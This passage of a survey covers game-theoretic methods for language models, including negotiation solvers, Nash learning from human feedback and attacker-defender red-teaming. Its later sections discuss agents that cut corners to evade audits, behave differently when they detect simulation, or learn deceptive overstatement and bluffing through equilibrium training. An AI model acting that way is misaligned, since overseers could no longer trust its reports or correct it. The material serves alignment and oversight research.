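In each game, players gained about four times as much by adopting the solver's policy as by abandoning it. But this NashConv counts only gains from switching to instructions on the list, so a player who could write any message might gain much more.

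The payoffs also come from a language model, the larger version of Google's PaLM 2. On test conversations with known outcomes, its errors averaged 6% of the payoff range in fruit trading and 7% in scheduling, and it got the sign of the payoff wrong 2% and 12% of the time, respectively. In one conversation that ended without agreement, it reported a trade of six kiwis for four blueberries. Random errors mostly cancel over 200 games, but the same model's payoffs are used both to define the game and to measure the gain. If the model consistently scored a certain tone too high, the solver would recommend that tone and the measured gain would rise even if the negotiating had not improved.

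The model often failed to follow its instructions. A second model tried to guess the instruction from each message, and succeeded for 47% of the larger model's debate messages and 43% of its fruit-trading messages (33% by chance for both), and 26% of its scheduling messages (14% by chance). The 75% success rate in the main text is for the smaller model in debate. These failures don't invalidate the equilibrium, because the tree contains the messages the model wrote under each instruction. But they make the strategies hard to interpret, since an instruction to be submissive often did not produce a submissive message. PaLM 2 dates from 2023, and current models probably follow such instructions much better.

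Gemp and colleagues also trained a small network to predict the solver's choice from the text of a conversation, so that they would not have to solve each new game. In equilibrium, players choosing between the network's guidance and the baseline picked the network with probability 76% in fruit trading but only 44% in scheduling. They suspect that the network's input, a numerical summary of the text, contains more information about tone than about which day to propose.

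### Instructions as a PSRO population

CFR can only choose among the instructions on the list. Gemp and colleagues therefore also tried PSRO, with instructions as the policies and replicator dynamics as the meta-strategy solver. The oracle prompts the language model for new instructions instead of using reinforcement learning, then tests each one against the current mixture and keeps the best.

In fruit trading, the population started with "calm", "assertive", "submissive" and "any", and "submissive" had the most weight. The oracle then added "angry", "relaxed" and "enthusiastic", and the final mixture was mostly "assertive", "angry" and "enthusiastic". On the same population, the Nash bargaining solution, a rule for choosing one fair and efficient deal between two players, favoured "calm". Fruit trading is general-sum, so the choice of solution concept determines whether the method recommends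 hard bargaining or politeness.

### Policies written as code

An instruction leaves most of the policy to the language model, which still has to write each message. Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro write the whole policy as a Python program. The prompt contains the rules, the inputs and outputs that the program must have, and the opponents in the current mixture, either as source code or as a summary that a language model writes. The rest of the PSRO loop stays the same, and the population consists of commented programs instead of neural networks. Yoram Bachrach and others had demonstrated a version of this in 2025 that sampled several programs and kept the best. Hennes and colleagues added ways of improving a program before it joins the population:

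- **Zero-shot** keeps the first program.
- **Linear refinement** tests the program against the mixture. While it loses on average, the model receives the score and tries again, up to ten times.
- **AlphaEvolve**, a DeepMind system, maintains many programs, asks a language model to modify the promising ones, and scores every new version.

Each method ran for 20 rounds on two games built on OpenSpiel. One was a match of 1,000 throws of rock-paper-scissors, scored against 43 hand-written programs, most from programming competitions. The other was 100 hands of Leduc poker against three opponents: a near-equilibrium policy from CFR+, a player that always calls, and a player that folds whenever it can.

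Hennes and colleagues report the average result against these opponents and the largest loss to any one of them. They call the second number "within population exploitability", but it is a much weaker test than exploitability because nobody trained an opponent to beat the policy. The table gives points per match in rock-paper-scissors.

| Method | Average result | Loss to worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
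| Linear refinement, opponents shown as code | 159.8 | 37.7 |
| Zero-shot, opponents summarised | 130.2 | 66.7 |
| AlphaEvolve | 50.5 | 25.2 |
| PSRO with reinforcement learning | −108.9 | 423.2 |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) choosing every throw | 193.2 | 67.2 |
| Chinchilla (70 billion parameters) choosing every throw | 201.0 | 45.8 |
| Contextual regret minimisation | 164.8 | 16.3 |

The programs did far better than ordinary PSRO, but ordinary PSRO was a weak baseline. Even after a search over its settings, this reinforcement-learning version scored far below random throws, which average about zero. The older methods are stronger baselines. Contextual regret minimisation, with figures from a 2023 study, had a better average and a smaller worst loss than any of the three program-writing methods in the table.

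The programs take much less computation to run than a language model that chooses every throw. Gemma needs 1,000 calls per match, while linear refinement needs at most about 220 calls to write the whole population, and the programs can then play any number of matches. The description of the opponents was also essential. Without it, the zero-shot method still averaged 135.3, but its worst loss was 614.2.

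In Leduc poker, the results are in chips per 100 hands.

| Method | Average result | Loss to worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | 49.3 | 4.4 |
| Linear refinement | 43.8 | 9.8 |
| Zero-shot | 40.4 | 19.6 |
| PSRO with reinforcement learning | 13.3 | 58.4 |
| CFR+ | 39.8 | 0.0 |

AlphaEvolve's higher average than CFR+ comes entirely from its games against the player that always calls, where it won 110.3 chips and CFR+ won 62.1. It won less than CFR+ from the player that folds (42.0 against 57.4) and lost 4.4 to CFR+. CFR+ has a worst loss of zero because the toughest opponent on its list is a copy of itself. CFR+ also doesn't try to exploit its opponents, so an opponent built to beat AlphaEvolve could win more from it than CFR+ did.

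The programs are readable, which was the main purpose of the method. The best poker program estimates the chance $f$ that the opponent will fold and the chance $e$ of having the better hand. In outline, with $P$ chips in the pot, it values a bet of $b$ chips at

$$fP + (1-f)\big[e(P+b) - (1-e)b\big].$$

Suppose the pot is 4 chips, the bet is 2 and the program has a weak hand that wins 20% of the time. Against an opponent who never folds, betting is worth −0.4 chips and checking through to the end is worth 0.8, so the program doesn't bluff. Against an opponent who folds 90% of the time, the same bet is worth about 3.6. A user can check this reasoning line by line, but an opponent can also check it for weaknesses.

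The best rock-paper-scissors program runs 32 predictors of the opponent's next throw in parallel and weights their votes by the fifth power of their scores. Its average of 238.3 would have placed it between second and third in the competition. The winners, *iocainebot* and *greenberg*, also ran many predictors at once, so Gemini may have learned the design from its training data. Hennes and colleagues acknowledge that the model probably knew strategies for the game, but argue that it still had to write a reply to a particular mixture of programs in the prompt. The version without that information failed, which supports their argument.

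### Language models that design solvers

In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, the model writes policies and the researchers supply the algorithm. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, the same four DeepMind researchers used AlphaEvolve with Gemini 2.5 Pro to change the algorithms themselves. For CFR, they let the model rewrite the code that accumulates regrets, turns regrets into a policy, and averages the policies. They scored each version by its exact exploitability after 1,000 rounds on four small OpenSpiel games, then tested the best one on 14 others.

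The result, VAD-CFR, had the lowest exploitability on 15 of the 18 games, compared with CFR+ and other versions designed by people. It was complicated, so the researchers removed its parts one at a time and found that three accounted for most of its success on unseen games. A simpler algorithm, WOP-CFR, keeps only those three.

WOP-CFR shrinks old regrets before adding the new one, by an amount that depends on their sign:

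$$R^t = d_t R^{t-1} + r^t, \qquad d_t = \begin{cases} \dfrac{t^{1.5}}{t^{1.5}+1} & \text{if } R^{t-1} \ge 0 \\[2ex] \dfrac{t^{-0.1}}{t^{-0.1}+1} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In round 100, a positive regret total keeps 99.9% of its value and a negative one only 39%. A total of −10 shrinks to about −0.1 after five rounds if the action's new regrets are zero. The reset in CFR+ has a similar effect.

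WOP-CFR also counts the latest regret a second time when it chooses the next policy, guessing that the next round will resemble the last. This extra count has a weight of $1/(1+t/100)$, which shrinks over time. Finally, it leaves the policies from the first 500 rounds out of the average. This delay mattered most. Without it, VAD-CFR's exploitability on the unseen games was about 100 times higher, by the researchers' trimmed average. But 500 rounds is half of the 1,000 that the search scored, so the best delay probably depends on how long a user plans to run the algorithm.

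The simpler version was about 24% less exploitable than VAD-CFR on the unseen games but about six times more exploitable on the four training games. Much of the complexity that the language model added therefore helped only on the training games.

The PSRO search had a similar outcome. It produced SHOR-PSRO, a meta-strategy solver that combined a form of regret matching with a changing bias toward the best single policy. When the researchers removed that bias, results on unseen games improved slightly. Their simplified solver, PM-PSRO, compares each policy's payoff with the plain average over the population, whereas ordinary regret matching uses the payoff of the current mixture. PM-PSRO was about 13% less exploitable than SHOR-PSRO on unseen games. The baselines included α-Rank, projected replicator dynamics and an exact Nash solver.

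The researchers list several limits. They ran the search only once, so they don't know how much the result varies. The training and test games mostly came from the same families, a person decided which parts to keep, and neither simplified algorithm has a proof of convergence. Computing exact exploitability limited them to games with fewer than 350,000 information states. They also gave PSRO exact best responses, which are unavailable in large games.

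Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, aimed to create search programs that can play an unfamiliar game from its rules. They split each program into a mechanism that is the same for every game and knowledge specific to one game. The mechanism controls which moves to explore, how to pass results back up the search tree and which move to play. The knowledge includes likely moves, an estimate of who is ahead and a way to guess hidden information. Language models write and improve both parts, and an automatic check rejects programs that look at the opponent's hidden cards.

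Good knowledge can make a mediocre mechanism look strong. To separate the two, they compare each mechanism $m$ with AlphaZero's standard search rule when both use the same knowledge. If $F(m)$ and $F_{\text{ref}}$ are the average payoffs of the two, and $U_{\max}$ is the highest payoff in the game, the score is roughly

$$\frac{F(m) - F_{\text{ref}}}{U_{\max} - F_{\text{ref}}}.$$

A mechanism that raises the average payoff from 0.2 to 0.6 in a game with a maximum of 1 closes half of the gap to the maximum and scores 0.5. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 also scores 0.5. This makes scores from easy and hard games comparable during the search.

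Language models wrote the programs but do not choose moves during play. Li and colleagues evolved and tested the programs on 50 OpenSpiel games and extended the tests to more than 400 environments, comparing them with 15 established search methods. They ranked the programs with α-Rank, which suits such a mixture because it can ignore each game's payoff scale, and with a second method that treats results as votes. The programs beat most of the established methods. One came first in all four groups of tests, but the researchers had picked it as the most consistent of several independent runs, so its record somewhat overstates typical performance.

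### How well language models play

Kuhn and Leduc poker can be unreliable tests of a language model's own play, because both games are in the research literature and the model may have seen their solutions in training. Fixed sets of games, such as the 2024 benchmark GTBench, also stop distinguishing between models once the best ones master them. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026), from Princeton University and Google, generates new games instead. It runs on its own engine rather than OpenSpiel, but uses the same theory to judge play.

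Each game is a two-player zero-sum card game with betting. One of them uses eight cards and deals three to each player. It includes chances to peek at the opponent's hand, possibly for a fee, a simultaneous round, and a card swap that depends on who holds a king. The researchers drew 12,351 games at random, kept 2,000 that passed checks for balance and playability, and chose 50 of those that differed as much as possible from one another. Twelve language models played more than 40,000 matches, with each pair of models swapping seats. Every match was a single deal, and the models had no memory of earlier matches.

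The strongest models were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored 0.72, 0.64 and 0.63 chips per game above the average model. Their margins of error overlap, so their order is uncertain. Meta's older Llama 3.3 came last, at 2.56 below the average. The gap between the best and worst models was 3.3 chips per game overall and 5.6 on the eight hardest games.

Such margins measure the models only against one another. Shadarevian and colleagues therefore solved 27 of the 50 games exactly and had ten models play against the equilibrium. The five frontier models lost 0.004 chips per deal on average, with a 95% interval from a loss of 0.24 to a gain of 0.28, and the three weakest lost 0.88. GPT-6 Astra's action was a best response to the equilibrium in 99.1% of its decisions.

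That result is easy to overinterpret, because a player who always chose rock in rock-paper-scissors would pass the same test. Shadarevian and colleagues found that the language models rarely randomise as an equilibrium player would, and that the strongest model almost always gave the same answer in the same situation. They then calculated how much a best response could win from a model's choices if the model's other moves followed the equilibrium, which was about 0.06 chips per deal for the top models and 0.13 for the weakest. In real play, a model would fail to randomise throughout the game, so these figures probably understate its exploitability. The hardest games were too large to solve.

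The same study tests the ability that *Code-Space Response Oracles* relies on, which is reading a strategy and responding to it. Language models wrote complete strategy programs, and other models played against those programs. On a scale where the worst possible response scores 0% and a perfect response scores 100%, frontier models that could read the opponent's program scored between 98% and 102% on five solved games, within sampling error of perfect. When the program was hidden, GPT-5.4 scored 81% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 71%. Current models therefore respond well to a strategy they can read, at least when the game is small.

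### Training and advice

Games can also be used to train language models. *Strat-Reasoner* (He, Lai and colleagues, 2026) builds on cognitive hierarchy theory, the model of human reasoning that gave deep cognitive hierarchies its name. Before each move, the language model writes down its guesses about what the opponent intended and what the opponent expects it to do, along with its own intention and its prediction of the next reply. During training, a judge compares these guesses with the opponent's actual reasoning and moves, and the language model earns more reward when they match. The method improved average performance by 22.1% across several games.

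In *STRATAGEM*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) used games to improve a language model's reasoning on other tasks. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, by self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game from the TextArena collection. A single policy played both sides, with no population or equilibrium solver. Training gave extra weight to games in which the model reasoned in general terms, such as by listing cases and computing expected values. They then tested the model on mathematics, science and programming. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 20%, which is three more correct answers on a test of only 30 problems.

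Leaving the model unchanged and giving it the equilibrium policy takes less compute. *SAGE* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks up the equilibrium probabilities for the current information state and puts them in the prompt as a starting point. The prompt also contains an estimate of the opponent's style and suggestions drawn from similar past hands, so that the model can depart from equilibrium when the opponent seems to have a weakness. The table gives average payoffs per game against six styles of opponent.

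| Method | Leduc poker | Liar's Dice | Goofspiel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.778 | 0.217 | 1.444 |
| With the equilibrium policy only | 0.953 | 0.394 | 1.411 |
| With all three kinds of guidance | 1.139 | 0.494 | 2.744 |

The equilibrium policy alone helped in two of the three games, and the full method did best in all three. But most of these opponents have exploitable habits, which favours a method that adapts. In direct matches of Leduc poker, the full method lost 2.97 chips per game to the language model that had only the equilibrium policy, and won 5 of 60 games.

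Sixty games per pairing is too few to show which side is stronger when results are close. The full method won an average of 0.5 chips per game against a policy trained with a sampling version of CFR. An exact equilibrium policy would not lose on average over both seats, so either the CFR policy was far from equilibrium or the result was due to luck.

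## Use in alignment

Alignment is the work of making AI systems act as people intend. Researchers have applied DeepMind's game theory to it mainly through a method for training language models on human preferences, in which two answers to the same question compete. Other researchers treat safety testing as a game between models that attack and models that defend. Equilibrium solvers might also help to predict or constrain AI agents that pursue their own goals, but this depends on several assumptions about the agents.

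### Preferences that no single score can represent

Developers usually tune language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give each answer $y$ a score $r(y)$ that explains their choices. The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, is the Elo formula in other units:

$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)}+e^{r(y')}}.$$

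The language model then learns to write answers with high scores. Like Elo ratings, these scores cannot represent a cycle, and cycles can arise even when each person's preferences are consistent. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three people and three answers.

| Person | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | A | B |
| 2 | B | C | A |
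| 3 | A | B | C |

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A score that agreed with all three majorities would need $r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A)$, which is impossible. The best-fitting scores are equal and predict an even chance in every comparison.

Munos and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, replace the reward model with a preference model, a network that reads two answers and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one to the other. This defines a game in which each of two players chooses a policy for writing answers, and each player's payoff is the probability that a person prefers their answer. The two payoffs add up to 1, so subtracting one half from each makes the game zero-sum. People would not prefer any other policy's answers to the equilibrium policy's more than half the time.

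In the example, the game is rock-paper-scissors with a payoff of 1/6 for a win, and the equilibrium strategy is to write each answer a third of the time. A model that always wrote A would lose two thirds of its comparisons to a model that always wrote C.

The two methods differ more when the groups are uneven. Suppose 30% of people rank the answers like person 1, 35% like person 2 and 35% like person 3. If annotators compare all pairs equally often, B gets the highest score, so a language model that only maximised the score would always write B, although 65% of people prefer A to B. In the equilibrium, the model writes A 40% of the time and the other two answers 30% each. If the first two groups swap sizes, the highest-scoring answer changes from B to A, while no answer's share in the equilibrium moves by more than ten percentage points. Munos and colleagues make the same point with a similar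 example and argue that the mixture better reflects a diverse population. An individual user still receives one of the three answers at random.

It is harder to say how often cycles occur in practice. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that a reward model can represent the majority preferences if and only if they contain no cycle. They also prove that if at least three annotators draw their rankings at random from a broad family of distributions, the chance that no cycle exists shrinks exponentially as the number of answers grows.

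A cycle among poor answers doesn't affect the equilibrium, though, if a majority prefers one answer to each of the others, because the equilibrium is then that single answer. Under the same assumptions, the chance that such an answer exists also goes to zero, but more slowly. With $n$ answers, it falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ for three annotators and nearly as $1/n$ for many annotators. Random rankings are a strong assumption, since people agree about the best answer to many factual questions.

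### The link to DeepNash

A preference model is most reliable for answers like those it saw in training. Munos and colleagues therefore penalise a policy $\pi$ for moving away from a reference $\mu$, the language model before this stage of training:

$$P_\tau(\pi \succ \pi') = P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\mu) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi',\mu).$$

Here $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that a person prefers an answer from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$, and $\tau$ sets the size of the penalty. This is the modified game used in regularised Nash dynamics, DeepNash's learning rule, with preferences as the payoffs. Munos and colleagues cite that rule and magnetic mirror descent (MMD), the update used in Ataraxos, as related methods. Rémi Munos, Mark Rowland and Bilal Piot worked on both DeepNash and Nash learning.

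DeepNash updates its reference policy, but Nash learning keeps its own fixed and so finds the equilibrium of the changed game. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies that equilibrium as a quantal response equilibrium, a concept from economics in which players choose better options more often but not always.

The equilibrium depends on the size of $\tau$. Suppose the three people in the table are the whole population, and the reference writes A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. With $\tau = 0.05$, the equilibrium is 45% A, 13% B and 42% C. With $\tau = 0.005$, each is within about two percentage points of one third.

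The algorithm, Nash-MD, repeats two steps, where $\eta$ is the learning rate:

1. Mix the current policy with the reference, multiplying their probabilities in the proportions $\pi_t^{1-\eta\tau}\mu^{\eta\tau}$ and rescaling so that they add up to 1. Call the result $\pi_t^\mu$.
2. Raise the probability of each answer according to how often people prefer it to answers from the mixture:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t^{\mu}(y)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\,P(y \succ \pi_t^{\mu})\big).$$

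If step 2 compared answers with those of the current policy instead of the mixture, this would be the MMD update in different notation. Munos and colleagues prove that the latest policy converges, so a developer doesn't have to store and run many old copies of a large language model, which fictitious play would require. After $T$ steps, the latest policy's KL divergence from the equilibrium is at most $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$. With $\tau = 0.05$, this bound guarantees a divergence of at most 0.01 after about 320,000 steps.

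The proof covers a table of probabilities with exact preferences. The neural version learns from sampled pairs of answers and mixes the two models' predictions one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, which gives a different mixture from the one in the proof.

### Results and later versions

Munos and colleagues tested the method on summarising Reddit posts, with Google's PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The parameter $\beta$ is the reference model's share of the opponent mixture, so $\beta = 0$ is self-play and $\beta = 1$ is training against the unchanged starting model.

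| Method | Judge prefers it to the RLHF model |
|---|---|
| Self-play, $\beta = 0$ | 48.9% |
| Nash-MD, $\beta = 0.125$ | 59.8% |
| Nash-MD, $\beta = 0.25$ | 51.9% |
| Nash-MD, $\beta = 0.375$ | 56.1% |
| Nash-MD, $\beta = 0.5$ | 50.1% |
| Nash-MD, $\beta = 0.625$ | 43.6% |
| Nash-MD, $\beta = 0.75$ | 28.4% |
| Best response to the starting model, $\beta = 1$ | 14.8% |

Mixing improved the results in small amounts but worsened them in large amounts. The judge preferred the version with $\beta = 0.125$ to every other model in the study, but its 59.8% is the best result from six settings, and the dip at 0.25 suggests that differences of a few points may be noise. Munos and colleagues say they did not aim to show that either approach is better, since the two rely on different learned models of human preference and they did not tune each separately.

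*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin et al., 2025) shares a co-author, Daniele Calandriello, with that paper. It studies plain self-play with a neural policy and proves that the latest policy converges if the penalty is large enough. Below that level, training may be unstable. Its remedy, Nash Prox, keeps the fixed reference of Nash learning and adds a second one, close to DeepNash's moving reference, that follows a moving average of the learner's past versions.

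*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) also proves that the latest policy converges under another mirror-descent algorithm. Other papers change the game. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) trains several policies at once, each with its own source of preferences, and *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the idea to image-generation models.

The most informative independent test is of a related method, Direct Nash Optimization, proposed by Corby Rosset and others in 2024. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), Tsai, Nanda and colleagues at the chip-design software company Synopsys rebuilt the method's practical version from its published description. In each of three rounds, the language model being trained writes five answers per prompt. A stronger model, GPT-4o, adds a sixth and scores them all. The language model then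 learns from pairs of answers whose scores differ clearly, usually by at least two points out of six.

The table shows how often GPT-4o, as judge, preferred each model's answers to its own, after a correction for the judge's tendency to favour long answers.

| Model | Before | After three rounds | Larger model of the same family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.7% | 45.3% | 41.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 6.8% | 18.4% | 23.1% |

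These gains are large, but GPT-4o was teacher, judge and opponent, and Tsai and colleagues trained each configuration only once. They cite a study in which judges favoured models trained on the judges' own data. Mistral's answers also grew from 1,375 to 7,506 characters on average, and a statistical correction may not fully offset this increase.

The gains are also weak evidence for the game theory. Cyclic preferences motivated the method, but they can't occur in this version because the annotator gives each answer to a prompt a single score. The proof covers an even mixture of all the policies from training, whereas the experiment uses only the last one. The choice of training data helped most. Leaving out GPT-4o's answers, leaving out pairs from earlier rounds, or accepting only pairs in which GPT-4o's answer won each lowered performance by 6 to 10 percentage points.

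Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools, offers a ready-made *Nash-MD Trainer* in its TRL library. There is little evidence that laboratories use such methods for released models. *Command A* (2025), the AI company Cohere's report on its language model of the same name, cites a preference-training method from a team that included Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and Matthieu Geist, who both moved to Cohere after working on Nash learning, but the citation does not establish that Cohere trained the model this way.

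### Attackers and defenders

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before others do. Developers can train one language model to write prompts that draw harmful replies from another, but an attacker that trains against a fixed target tends to repeat whatever worked. In *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023) point to an earlier attacker of this kind that used just two themes in 78% of its attacks.

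Their remedy, developed mainly at Peking University, is a game between a population of attackers and the defenders. The game has two levels, with each token a move within a message and each complete message a move in the conversation, where the two sides alternate for several rounds. The attacker scores higher when the defender's replies are toxic, and the defender scores higher when they are helpful and harmless.

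The solver follows the PSRO loop and weights the policies using a Nash solver and fictitious play. A diversity measure rewards attackers for differing from one another.

Ma and colleagues report that the attackers found more varied and less obvious attacks than earlier methods, and that longer conversations made both sides stronger. The researchers also found that the game has the shape of a spinning top, with many cycles among moderately strong strategies and few among the weakest or strongest. This supports their use of a population.

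Later work often models the game with just one attacker and one defender. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) gives the defender −1 for an unsafe reply and at least 0 for a safe one, while the attacker tries to minimize that reward. The paper proves that every reply is safe at a Nash equilibrium. If some prompt drew an unsafe reply, the attacker could send it every time and keep the defender's reward at −1. The defender could then do better by always replying safely, so the pair would not have been at equilibrium.

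The argument treats the reply to each prompt as fixed, but language models sample their replies. Suppose a prompt draws an unsafe reply, worth −1 to the defender, 1% of the time and a reply worth 0.5 otherwise. The defender's average payoff on that prompt is 0.485, so an attacker who can hold the defender to 0.4 with other prompts has no reason to send it. The defender can therefore still have this weakness at equilibrium.

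*MAGIC* (2026) uses a stricter target, subgame-perfect equilibrium, which here means the best possible reply to every prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends. That removes the weakness as long as a safe reply always exists. In both papers, however, "safe" means safe according to the reward. Training stops well short of an exact equilibrium, so the theorems describe the method's target and don't guarantee that the finished model reaches it.

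*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) places this work in the same line of research as Nash learning. It describes a variant in which one language model plays both attacker and defender. Sharing the network saves memory, but the model a developer would release has also been trained to attack.

### Safety agendas and AI debate

Google DeepMind's general safety plan has little need for a game solver. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on misuse by people and on misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly an AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) Against misuse, it proposes looking for dangerous capabilities early and responding with security, access restrictions and monitoring. A developer can apply these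 measures to one system without working out how several agents would respond to one another.

Two other Google DeepMind papers focus on interactions between agents. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that general capability may first appear in groups of less capable agents that work together. They propose putting such agents in controlled markets with audits, reputations and human oversight. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by an overlapping team, considers auctions for sharing out resources fairly. Neither abstract mentions an algorithm for computing equilibria. Empirical games, which researchers already use to study auctions, would suit that task.

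*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) sorts failures between agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Its case studies of collusion include algorithmic pricing at German petrol stations. A solver alone would not settle such a case, as a small example shows. Two stations each charge a high or a low price every day. Each earns 3 if both charge the high price and 1 if both charge the low one. If their prices differ, the cheaper station earns 4 and the other earns nothing.

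If the stations compete for only one day, the only equilibrium is for both to charge the low price. If they meet repeatedly, each can charge the high price until the other undercuts it, then charge the low price forever. This is an equilibrium whenever the chance of another day is at least one third. Always charging the low price is also an equilibrium. A regulator who computed an equilibrium could therefore find either competition or collusion, depending on the algorithm.

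*AI Safety via Debate* (Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, 2018) proposes another game-based method, which does not need a solver. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a human judge picks the winner. The theoretical case for debate is a proof about optimal play. If the debaters disagree about the result of a million-step calculation, one states what the halfway point should look like, and the other chooses which half to dispute. They repeat this until, after 20 rounds, a single step remains, which the judge can check. A debater who defends the correct result can always steer towards the opponent's error, so the honest debater wins if both play well.

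The solver that Gemp and colleagues applied to debate finds the style that persuades a language-model judge, whether or not the claim is true. The proof for AI debate assumes optimal players and a judge who never errs on the final step, and real debates may not meet either condition.

### Whether solvers could predict or constrain AI agents

Researchers might use a solver to predict what capable agents will do in a market or a negotiation, or to compute an overseer policy that works whatever the agents do. Prediction requires knowing what each agent gains and loses. Both uses require a simulator that can replay the situation, a manageable set of strategies, and an equilibrium concept that fits the game.

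Developers know some payoffs exactly, because they write the training rewards and an auction's rules determine what each bidder pays. But an agent doesn't necessarily pursue its training reward after training ends, and what it does pursue is often what a safety researcher wants to find out.

Misjudging an agent's payoffs can lead to large losses for its overseer. Suppose an agent gains 1 by cutting a corner unnoticed and loses 9 if an audit catches it. If the overseer audits a share $p$ of its jobs, cutting corners is worth $1 - 10p$ to the agent, so announcing a rate of 11% should be enough to deter it. If the overseer loses 1 per audit and 10 per unnoticed fault, its average loss is then 0.11 per job. But if the agent really loses only 1 when caught, it will cut corners on every job, and the overseer's average loss rises to about 9.

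An overseer who assumes the worst audits every job and loses 1. The overseer can choose this policy without knowing the agent's payoffs, because the worst case depends only on the overseer's own. This is the main advantage of treating an unknown agent as the opponent in a zero-sum game. The drawback is that the overseer is more cautious than a well-understood agent would require.

These methods need a simulator of the agent's interactions. Language models are easier to study than people because a researcher can restart the same model from the same point many times, as Gemp and colleagues did to build their game trees. But nobody can reset the customers, companies and officials an agent deals with, so a simulator has to replace them with models, and errors in those models become errors in the payoffs. An agent that can tell a simulation from real use may also behave differently in each, and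 the solver's results would then apply only to the simulation.

Game-theoretic analysis needs a list of strategies, but nobody can list everything an agent might write or do. PSRO doesn't need a full list because it adds strategies as it finds them. If the question is how a dozen existing models would fare against one another, the list is those models.

An equilibrium of the listed strategies protects only against those strategies, and the strategies nobody has thought of matter most for safety. Double oracle's exact search would find any better response, but reinforcement learning and language models may miss one, so if they find no successful attack, that is only limited evidence that none exists.

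**A meaningful equilibrium.** A zero-sum model is often reasonable for an attacker and a defender, and the guarantees for two players then apply. They fail in most dealings between agents, because interests partly overlap. Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing the rules. For example, if the highest bidder in an auction pays the second-highest bid, each bidder does best by bidding what the item is worth to them, whatever the others do, as long as the bidders don't collude. A platform that sends signals to its agents can also aim for a correlated equilibrium. But if nobody controls the rules, as with the two petrol stations, several equilibria may be equally plausible.

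The language models that Shadarevian and colleagues tested rarely randomised as an equilibrium player would, so the equilibrium probabilities would predict their individual moves badly. But the strongest model seldom chose an action that does worse against an equilibrium opponent. An equilibrium may therefore be more useful for predicting which actions a capable agent will avoid than which it will choose.

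These points favour using solvers to constrain agents rather than to predict them. A worst-case policy for an overseer can work even if an agent is irrational or has unknown goals, and it does not depend on which of several equilibria the agents reach. It still depends on the simulator and the list of strategies. The best candidates are narrow settings with written rules, such as auctions, automated negotiations with a fixed set of offers, and audits.

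### Whether equilibrium training teaches deception

Solvers might also make agents less safe. DeepNash learned to bluff because bluffing helps a player win when the opponent cannot identify the player's pieces. If developers train language models towards an equilibrium in settings with hidden information, the training could favour misleading statements for the same reason.

This could happen in Nash learning even without an opponent to outwit. For example, a model might be able to answer a question with an honest "probably" or a confident falsehood, and 60% of annotators might prefer the falsehood because they cannot check it. These preferences contain no cycle, so the equilibrium policy of the plain preference game always gives the false answer. Adding a penalty for moving away from the reference model only makes the false answer less frequent. If the reference model gives the false answer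 10% of the time and $\tau = 0.05$, the equilibrium policy gives it about 45% of the time.

An accurate reward model would also score the falsehood higher, so the fault lies more in the annotators' judgements than in the choice of an equilibrium. Tests that measure only which answer a judge prefers, such as the summarisation experiment, cannot detect the problem.

Equilibrium training gives models practice against opponents that adapt. A language model that always overstates its case in a negotiation soon stops being believed, so a well-trained one would overstate only as often as the other side can tolerate. Occasional deception of this kind is harder to notice than constant overstatement. Training attackers for red-teaming also produces models good at manipulation, which is useful for testing but a risk if they are released or share a network with the defender.

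However, bluffing in Stratego is within the rules that both players accepted, and DeepNash's network can only play Stratego, so its bluffs are not evidence of a general tendency to deceive. Equilibrium calculations can also help discourage deception by showing when an agent would benefit from it. In the audit example, if cutting a corner means making a false claim, the solver gives the rate of checking at which honesty becomes the agent's best response. This requires the overseer to know what the agent stands to gain and to recognise a false claim when checking one.
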